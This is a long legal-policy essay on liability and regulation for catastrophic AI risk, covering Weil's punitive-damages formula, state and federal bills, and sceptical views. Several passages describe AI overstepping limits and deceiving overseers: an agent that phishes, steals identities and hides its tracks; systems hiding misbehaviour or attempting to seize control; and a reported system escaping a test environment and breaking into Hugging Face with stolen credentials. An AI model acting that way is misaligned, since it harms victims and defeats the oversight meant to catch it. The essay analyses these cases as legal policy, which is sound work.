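Weil calls EA an average but doesn't give the weights. If each injury is weighted by its damages, then EA = [sum of (CP × EP)] / CT. CT × EA then equals the sum in brackets, so the two cancel and the awards add up to N. In the example, the other plaintiffs share the remaining $77.6 billion.

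A simple average would not work. With just two plaintiffs, one might have $2 million of damages and an elasticity of 0.6, and the other $98 million and an elasticity of 0.2. The simple average would still be 0.4, but the awards would be $2.4 billion and $39.2 billion, which together are barely half of N.

The meaning of CT matters just as much. Weil defines it as expected harm, but suggests that a court could use the harm the system had actually done, since the company would probably withdraw it after the first serious failure. Suppose a system that poses an $80 billion risk has a one in ten chance of doing $100 million of compensable harm and otherwise does none. If the court used the actual $100 million, the company would pay $80 billion one time in ten, so it would expect to pay only $8 billion. If the court used the expected $10 million, the awards would total $800 billion when the accident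 happened, so the company would expect to pay the full $80 billion. Using actual harm is simpler, but it gives companies too little reason for caution whenever they have a good chance of avoiding a visible accident.

Weil also gives a smaller example with the same simplification. A hundred patients in a clinical trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times her actual loss.

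Estimating N and the elasticities is itself a scientific problem. Weil expects each side to bring experts and the jury to choose between them. He can accept a good deal of error in the estimates because companies respond to what they expect to pay, so juries only need to avoid consistently setting figures too high or too low. If a statute announced the rule beforehand, the rule could work even if no jury ever made an award, because companies would take precautions to avoid one.

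### Punishing a company that was careful

The requirement of malice or recklessness would block the $2.4 billion award at the first step. Weil compares recklessness to gross negligence, a failure of care so bad that even most careless people would have avoided it. Under strict liability, a company could owe the patient ordinary damages even if its conduct fell far below the threshold for punitive damages.

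Weil replies that this threshold doesn't fit the best reason for punitive damages, which is that ordinary damages sometimes deter too little. He builds on the law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued that punitive damages should make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes paying. If only one victim in four sues, for example, a company that pays each successful plaintiff four times her loss ends up paying for all the harm it did. This reasoning applies whether or not the company acted with malice. Weil extends it from victims who don't sue to victims who couldn't, because a catastrophe had killed them or closed the courts.

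Judges have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's rule, and Weil said on AXRP that people should not expect them to adopt his. One reason may be that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to condemn bad behaviour, which would make it unjust to impose a multibillion-dollar punishment on a company that took every reasonable precaution. A state legislature could remove the threshold by statute, and Weil thinks this is the more likely route. He still wants lawyers to make the argument in court, because success in one state would be valuable and failure might at least bring the issue to legislators' attention.

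### The constitutional ratio

The Supreme Court has interpreted the US Constitution's guarantee of due process to limit punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be valid. The award in the worked example is 1,200 times the patient's loss.

Weil notes that some precedents allow high multiples. The best known is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual losses, a ratio of 526 to 1. The main opinion took into account how much the victim could have lost if TXO's scheme had succeeded. Weil reasons similarly about near misses, but TXO had acted deliberately and in bad faith.

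A later case, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), is a bigger problem for him. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and said that the potential harm in its earlier cases meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of N is potential harm to other people. The patient's own share of the extinction risk is worth $10, which is one millionth of $10 million.

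Weil replies that a statute would help, because part of the Court's concern is that companies should have fair notice of what they might have to pay. A law that set out the formula in advance would give them that notice. But such a law would not obviously satisfy the rule in *Williams*, which concerns whose injuries the award may punish. Weil's published replies seem weaker on this obstacle than on any other, and a state that adopted his formula could expect a challenge in the Supreme Court.

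### Paying part of the award to society

Even if the award survived, it would seem odd to give $2.4 billion to someone who had lost $2 million. In 2003, the tort scholar Catherine Sharkey proposed that courts treat part of some punitive awards as "societal damages", to compensate people the defendant had harmed who were not in court. The money could go into a fund for them. Several states already take a share of punitive awards for public purposes.

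The abstract of Weil's paper includes a similar idea, which is to divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Diverting most of the money wouldn't weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on what the company pays. If the fund took 99% of the award in the example, the patient would still receive $24 million, which is plenty of reason to sue. The fund could also pay for safety research that no single company has enough incentive to do.

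Sharkey had in mind people whom the defendant had already injured, whereas Weil's award is for injuries that nobody has suffered. Sharkey also wrote before *Williams*, a decision that makes it harder to base an award on harm to people outside the case. A legislature might do better to label the payment as compensation or a civil charge, but the courts would decide whether the new label mattered.

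### The price of a painless extinction

If courts applied the ordinary rules on fatal accidents to human extinction, N could be zero. After a death, the victim's estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. Certain relatives can sue separately for their own losses, such as a parent's income and care. In almost every state, neither claim covers the value of the victim's life to the victim. A quick and painless extinction would cause no medical bills or suffering and leave no bereaved relatives. If punitive damages are meant to replace the compensation that courts would otherwise have ordered, courts would have no basis for awarding them.

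Weil doubts that even a judge who accepted the rest of his argument would go this far. He would still like states to amend their wrongful-death statutes so that damages include the value of life to the person who died. Alternatively, judges could decide that these punitive damages need not match what survivors could have claimed.

The figure of $10 million per life also involves choices. US agencies use it to decide whether a regulation is worth its cost. They base such figures on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying, not on a judgement about the loss of everyone at once. The example applies this American value to the whole world and leaves out future generations. Weil told AXRP that companies should feel the loss of "all future civilization" as well as eight billion deaths. Including people who might have lived over thousands of years could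 raise N many times over, to a level no company could pay even for a tiny risk. The award is proportional to the value chosen, so a jury that put the average life at $5 million would halve it.

### Will any legislature do this?

Several of these replies depend on new statutes, but legislatures usually change tort law to limit liability, typically because insurance has become expensive for doctors or businesses. When asked on AXRP how often legislatures make it easier to sue, Weil said they almost never do. He was talking to state legislators about parts of his proposal at the time, and found that many were afraid to act against the wishes of technology companies.

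He hopes AI will be different. If a frightening accident made politicians consider a ban or a pause on large models, a law that made companies pay for the harm they caused would look moderate by comparison. He wants the details ready for that moment. He adds that courts have been more willing than legislatures to extend liability, so strict liability for AI might come from judges even if the new punitive damages can't.

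By late 2026 liability had powerful supporters in Washington. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both say liability would work better than new safety rules. But they are defending existing liability law, which Weil considers inadequate. The draft CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in October, comes closer to his view. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

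Strict liability therefore has a sponsor in Congress, but punitive damages for catastrophes that never happened are a much larger request. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI and the US insurance market, also recommends expanding punitive damages for this purpose, along with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. It recommends looser rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, possibly including future self-driving cars.

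### Harms with no one to sue

Weil accepts that lawsuits cannot address some dangers. Suppose Meta publishes a model that anyone can download, and Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up with the leading companies. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that hurts people. Meta's decision contributed to the injuries, but no court would hold Meta liable for them, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of such releases may be justified.

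Foreign developers with no assets in the United States could ignore an American judgment, and companies might move abroad to avoid liability. A treaty requiring countries to enforce one another's judgments would help, though Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Governments that built dangerous systems could usually claim immunity from lawsuits, and officials care less about damages than companies do.

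In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil discusses why companies would do too little safety research even if they had to pay for all their own accidents. A company that discovers a better way to control AI bears the cost of the research, while its competitors share the benefit. Weil would therefore add prizes and public funding to liability.

### When small failures disappear

The proposal gives companies a reason to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, but they might do so without making a catastrophe less likely. A developer could train its system never to deceive trial patients without fixing whatever made it deceptive. The developer could also settle claims quietly before they reached a jury.

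The formula offers some protection against a developer reducing only the compensable harm. Suppose the developer in the worked example halved that harm to $50 million but left the extinction risk unchanged. The patient with $2 million of injuries would then account for 4% of that harm, and her punitive award would double to $4.8 billion if the elasticities stayed the same. The company would save $50 million in compensatory damages, but to reduce its punitive damages it would have to reduce the uninsurable risk.

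This protection fails if the company eliminates the small accidents, because then nobody can sue. It also fails if a system is capable enough to hide its misbehaviour until it can do irreparable damage. Weil regards both as real weaknesses, though he sees no strong reason to think such cases likely. He expects many dangerous systems to be noticed early, either because they try to seize control and fail or because they pursue only some narrow, immediate goal.

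Weil's scheme would need many near misses to cover the largest losses. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure against, and with ten near misses, one only ten times larger. His paper assumes an insurable maximum of $1 trillion, so 1,000 near misses would cover a loss of $1 quadrillion. At $10 million a life, extinction would be a loss 80 times larger and would need 80,000 near misses for every extinction. Weil told AXRP that existing policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and at that limit the number rises to eight million.

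By these figures, liability would make the developer of the system with a one in a million chance of causing extinction bear the full $80 billion only if the developer expected enough near misses. If it can pay $1 trillion, it must expect at least an 8% chance of one. If it can pay only $10 billion, it must expect eight, although it would probably have to withdraw the system after the first. Liability would then still discourage some of the risk, but the company would bear less than the full amount. Weil says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

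## The case for regulation first, with lawsuits filling the gaps

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung value tort law, but they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. When they wrote in May 2024, the United States had hardly any rules for frontier AI, and they wanted lawsuits to serve as a stopgap until legislatures passed some. After that, lawsuits would keep a supporting role, as they do for aircraft, nuclear power, cars and food.

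### What lawsuits can do without new rules

Tort law already applies to AI developers, whether or not anyone predicted the particular accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who, while assessing a new model's abilities, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Even if no agency had a rule about such tests, the machines' owners could sue the developer for negligence. After hearing how the worm got out, the court would decide what precautions the developer should have taken.

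Companies may also find courts harder to influence than a regulator. An agency that relies on AI companies for information can drift towards their view of the risks, a problem political scientists call regulatory capture. Tort cases are instead spread across many judges and juries in 50 states. The protection is partial because industries have often persuaded legislatures to limit liability, and AI companies can afford to lobby in many states.

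Lawsuits would still be useful once regulation existed. A company that skipped a compulsory test, hoping the agency wouldn't notice, would risk paying damages as well as a fine if someone got hurt. Courts can also hold companies to a higher standard than regulations set. If every other developer runs a safety test that no regulation requires, a court may well find the one that skips it careless.

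### Where lawsuits fall short

Many victims would never find out they had a claim. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may have no idea that AI was involved, let alone whose. Other harms, such as interference in an election, don't injure any particular person or property in a way that courts recognise.

Catastrophic harm also poses a problem for lawsuits because a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Weil would address this with punitive damages after near misses. Van der Merwe and colleagues would have the law require precautions directly, so that a company's duty to take them wouldn't depend on how much it could pay.

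Courts are also slow. Years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and final judgment, and most viable claims settle without producing a ruling other companies could learn from. A developer could release several generations of models before an appeal court decided what care it owed when it built the first. Weil accepts this criticism and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance, so his approach would need new statutes almost as much as regulation does.

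Another weakness is that liability leaves each company to judge its own risks. Suppose five companies could each build the same model, which would earn its developer $8 billion but carry an expected liability of $10 billion. None of them should release it. If they estimate the liability at $6 billion, $9 billion, $10 billion, $11 billion and $14 billion, their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic company releases the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Weil's insurance requirement would have a more cautious insurer judge the risk too, though a developer could shop around for the most optimistic one.

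Negligence law can discourage companies from testing their models for dangers. A developer that finds its model can help make a biological weapon has created evidence that a future plaintiff could use against it. A regulator can require developers to run such tests and record the results. Strict liability would also reduce the problem, because the company would owe damages whether or not its records showed carelessness.

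### Regulating systems as well as uses

A legislature that prefers regulation could make separate rules for each use of AI, so that one agency checks medical software and another checks self-driving cars. Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the law should also regulate AI systems themselves.

This matters for catastrophic risk because a model can cause an accident before it has any customers, as with the escaped worm. No regulator of medicine, transport or finance would have had a reason to inspect that model. The same is true if spies steal a model from its developer, or if the developer uses it only for internal research. A model on general release raises a different problem, because thousands of businesses may build on it and a single fault could affect all of them at once.

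Rules for AI systems need a way to identify the dangerous ones before anyone decides how to use them. Legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

### Do regulators know enough?

Weil's main reply to van der Merwe and colleagues is that a regulator must estimate the same risk as a jury, but earlier and with less evidence. He adds that companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause would probably take the most clearly worthwhile precautions without being ordered to.

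The main AI safety bill in Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), lends some support to Weil's argument. It defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. An evaluator applying that test would have to make much the same estimate that Weil asks of juries, but before any accident had provided evidence.

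The best answer to Weil is that a jury knows more than a regulator only if an accident has already happened and left people able to sue. If no such accident comes first, no jury considers the danger, and the regulator's poor estimate of the risk is the only one with legal effect. An agency can also improve its estimate by ordering tests, reading unpublished records and delaying a release until the results arrive. Courts have no staff to do this and must wait for a plaintiff. Some duties, such as protecting a model from theft, also make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

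Regulators can do harm. An overly strict rule could delay a useful medicine, and a mistaken federal standard would bind every developer at once, whereas one jury's mistake might offset another's. Unlike an extinction, however, a bad rule can be corrected. Since Weil concedes that governments may need to approve systems in advance if near misses are rare, much of the dispute is over the factual question of how often dangerous systems will fail in small ways before they cause a catastrophe.

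The two sides disagree less about nuclear power than Weil suggests. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear operators buy insurance and capped their liability, which left the public to bear the largest losses. Weil objects to using the act as a model for AI because he wants developers to bear those losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention the act only as an example of a legislature rewriting liability rules, and they don't recommend its cap.

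### From SB 1047 to the state laws in force

California's SB 1047 was an early attempt to regulate AI systems whatever their use. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

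A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and is much less demanding. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and keeping to it. The penalty for each violation can be up to $1 million.

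New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before two members of Congress released a federal draft in June 2026.

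### The FRONTIER Act

That federal draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had long wanted to override state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wanted more oversight. It would have displaced state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass it as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

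In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It would displace state rules on fewer subjects, but with no end date. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill and shows that it went to House committees on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

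The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the mass death discussed in most of the legal literature. The largest developers would have to hire outside evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department and let them see unredacted records. According to *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

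The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only if the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The order would normally stay in force during the case, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

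Ordinary violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, so one lasting a year could cost $365 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is one ten-thousandth of the $10 billion that a company must have spent on AI over three years to count as one of the FRONTIER Act's largest developers.

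The official who would administer the bill could raise the computing threshold but, going by the summary, could not lower it. If better training methods let companies build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to lower the threshold itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

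### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block models it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

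The proposal described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) uses the tort law term "duty of care" but works more like regulation. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty would therefore apply before anyone got hurt, and developers would have to supply the evidence.

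The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a dispute over who should run the safety tests. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her own framework for catastrophic risks in October, and a House Democrat released draft legislation the same day to make AI developers easier to sue.

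### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. A company spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said the bill reflected proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. The draft's thresholds for harm are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the government would find it much harder to stop a model under Anthropic's bill.

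The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order first and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

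One argument for involving a judge early is that an administration could use emergency powers to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic, which the executive branch has already targeted, wrote the draft partly to protect itself. But a hearing takes time, and the government could use these powers only when the danger was imminent.

The draft's evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does prefer the draft to the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

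### Who could still sue

As far as their published terms show, none of these measures gives people injured by AI a general right to sue developers for breaking the measure's rules. The measures differ mainly in who enforces them and what would happen to claims under existing state law.

| Measure | Latest known status | Who enforces it | Can injured people sue under it? | Effect on state tort claims |
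|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | California's attorney general | No | None |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's attorney general | No, though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing | None |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | New York's attorney general | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees since July 2026 | Commerce Department, US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Only evaluators, and only for wilful misconduct | Blocks most catastrophe claims against evaluators; largely spares claims against developers |
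| Senate draft | Stalled, 29 September 2026 | Probably the commerce secretary | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision, October 2026 | Commerce Department, through a federal court | No such right reported | Bars state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on developers for publishing safety information, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The Act would not affect "generally applicable laws" that don't single out AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law.

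Some claims would fall near the boundary. If a plaintiff argued that a developer was negligent for not publishing its test results, the developer could reply that a verdict against it would amount to a new state rule on disclosure. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where it held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for certain medical devices barred an injured patient's tort claims. The exception for general laws would probably preserve the AI plaintiff's claim, but she would likely have to litigate the point first.

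A state law that made AI developers strictly liable for injuries would single them out, so that exception would not cover it. The law might not need the exception, because paying for injuries is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. A state law requiring the insurance Weil proposes looks more vulnerable, because the bill defines auditing to include some approvals that a developer must get before releasing a model.

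The bill gives evaluators much more protection. If a model that a licensed evaluator had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the evaluator only for death or serious physical injury resulting from wilful misconduct. They would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". An evaluator that had followed the rules would not be liable. Without some protection, few firms might agree to assess models that could cause billions of dollars of damage, but this much protection removes most of their financial reason to do more than the rules require.

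Van der Merwe and colleagues warned about that effect when they discussed similar liability protections for developers. They opposed broad protection like Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They were more open to protecting companies that met set standards, but feared that this could freeze safety practices while researchers still knew little about what worked.

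The Senate draft could have the largest effect on injured people, depending on what counts as a state law. A Senate Commerce Committee document about an earlier proposal to stop states from regulating AI argued that courts would read "regulating" to include product liability and other tort claims. If the senators used similarly broad wording and let only the government enforce the new duty of care, a company could breach that duty and cause a disaster without owing its victims any compensation.

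## The case against new liability rules for catastrophic AI risk

Weil would start with lawsuits and van der Merwe and colleagues would start with regulation, but they all want the law to change. Sceptics raise three independent objections. Some think courts can deal with AI using existing rules, some fear that more lawsuits would hold back useful products, and some consider human extinction too speculative a basis for law.

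### What elevators taught the courts

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators usually respond to new technology too soon. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that general rules such as negligence can cover most inventions and that judges should adapt those rules case by case.

One of Dickinson's examples is the passenger elevator. A New York department store installed one in 1857 but removed it because customers refused to ride in it. When people later sued over accidents, courts applied ordinary negligence. Defendants had to take reasonable care over materials and workmanship, and following industry custom did not guarantee a defence. Legislatures passed some laws that now look odd. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the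 morning. The history is less one-sided than he suggests, though, because other statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors.

Dickinson accepts that AI will produce hard cases. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hit another vehicle, and nobody may be able to tell whether the cause was the code, the training data or an interaction between parts. A court could leave the loss with the victim, since negligence law doesn't compensate every accident. It could instead apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which presumes carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily doesn't happen without it. A federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software bug. A third option is strict liability for physical injuries, which Dickinson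 calls "a viable path".

On that last point he is close to Weil. He objects less to strict liability than to legislatures writing special rules for AI. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) also relies on existing tort law, but would use it to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous. People who agree that current law is adequate can therefore disagree about how much developers should pay under it.

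Dickinson draws on other scholars who prefer general rules. Eugene Volokh concluded that defamation law already covers false accusations by chatbots, because a company can be liable for careless design even if no human wrote the words. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued in 1996 that law schools should teach general principles instead of a separate law of cyberspace. Ramakrishnan also favours negligence but agrees with Dickinson only in part. He calls the existing regulation of AI development "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main check on developers only until regulation becomes stronger.

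The best reply is a hypothetical in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025). A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user was careful, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer failed to take, so they may recover nothing.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. The developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. For these, the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind the court would infer from a person acting the same way, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

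*Res ipsa loquitur* might not help these victims. Engineers know how to build cars that don't accelerate by themselves, so unexplained acceleration suggests that someone was careless. If even careful developers can't reliably stop their agents from stealing, a theft doesn't suggest carelessness, so the doctrine is least useful for the systems that are hardest to control.

Dickinson also mentions a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all people and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose the average is $1,000 of harm a year. A new system causes $100 of harm in an ordinary year but has a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. That chance adds $1 million a year to the expected harm, but a court that counted only past injuries would find the system ten times safer than average.

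Much of the remaining disagreement is about institutions. Dickinson thinks legislators can't learn enough to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, since experts still disagree even about moderate drinking after at least a century of interest. He also expects that large companies will shape any statute in their own favour and that legislators will be slow to update it. These criticisms are strongest against detailed technical requirements. SB 358 would instead leave courts to apply a general test, so it should go out of date more slowly, although lobbyists could still weaken it before it passed.

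### The White House chooses lawsuits

The Trump administration also preferred existing law to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that Scott Bessent ruled out a "liability shield" for AI laboratories. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. Bessent said the laboratories could not warn of a 10% chance of extinction and also ask the government to relieve them of liability. He added that they could slow down whenever they wanted. President Trump said the government already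 had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies.

However, a developer without a liability shield still owes nothing if a court finds that it broke no duty. Lawsuits are also least useful against extinction, the harm Bessent gave as his example.

Several experts doubted that current law was ready even for smaller incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts thought prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the system to hack. Civil lawsuits remained possible, but Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it was unsettled whether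 AI companies had a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users shared the responsibility.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for failing to lock the cage. He thought this was a decent way to think about AI models, though he hesitated to call them unlocked tigers. His comparison describes negligence, whereas under strict liability the owner of an escaped tiger pays even if the cage was properly locked. People harmed by an AI agent would therefore have to prove that someone failed to take a reasonable precaution only if the court applied negligence.

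Victims also need to know whom to sue. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies had to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. That demand looks more like regulation than reliance on lawsuits, but it could help victims identify a defendant. The dispute over what existing law covers is mostly factual, and court decisions will gradually settle it.

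### Would liability slow useful products?

Dean Ball thinks tort law probably does apply to AI, and this worries him. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he notes that innovative American technologies, such as Covid vaccines, rocket launches, phone masts and social media, have often had some protection from lawsuits. Software has had less formal protection, since developers disclaim liability in the terms users must accept and lawyers have struggled to say what careful programming requires. Ball fears that wider liability could end two decades of software-led growth.

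His examples show that technologies can flourish with legal protection, but not that they need it. Cars and most medicines developed without a general shield from liability. US space launch companies must insure against injuries to the public or show that they could pay the claims themselves.

Ball is more persuasive about unpredictability. Judges, juries and scholars built strict products liability largely without legislation, so a developer can't be sure what rule a future court will apply to a model it releases today. He compares the results to a casino, in which only the luckiest litigants win large settlements. A model that millions of people use for thousands of purposes would be especially hard to insure under such a system.

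For this reason, Ball would give developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for new obligations. He calls leaving the law as it is the "highest risk approach" for them. Under one proposal, a regulator would set technical standards, and developers that met them would get immunity or a firm limit on liability. The regulator could be a government agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like the one that oversees US securities brokers. Under another proposal, industry or a standards body would publish best practices, and companies that followed them would have a safe harbour from lawsuits. A start-up with a different method could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. Ball worries that political pressure could distort the regulator's work, and that courts could gradually weaken the safe harbour.

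Under his most original proposal, a developer and a business customer would each have an AI system negotiate a contract that sets out who pays if something goes wrong. A developer might offer a florist generous cover but ask a hospital to bear more of the risk. Joining the scheme would shield the developer from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about training, reliability and testing.

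One reader replied that the central question was what a careless developer owed to an injured stranger who had no contract with it. Ball had suggested that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but neither party would have much reason to be generous to them. If lawmakers set the minimum payment, they would in effect be writing a liability rule. Weil also distinguishes customers from strangers, who need the law's help more because they can't influence a company by taking their business elsewhere.

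Ball acknowledges that his contracts would not suit a catastrophe, such as an accidental pandemic caused by a drug company doing research with an AI scientist. For such risks he suggests collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards aimed only at preventing catastrophe. This puts him closer to the supporters of regulation than to Dickinson on catastrophic risk.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues, in Weil's summary, that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that judges lack the technical expertise to apply the rules consistently. Weil replies that strict liability has no list of requirements that could vary between states, because a company simply pays for the harm it causes. This addresses the cost of compliance, but court awards would still differ because many states, but not all,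 cap damages. A start-up would also find a large insurance premium harder to afford than Google would. Weil's insurance requirement should not affect most small companies, but it would affect one that built a dangerous model.

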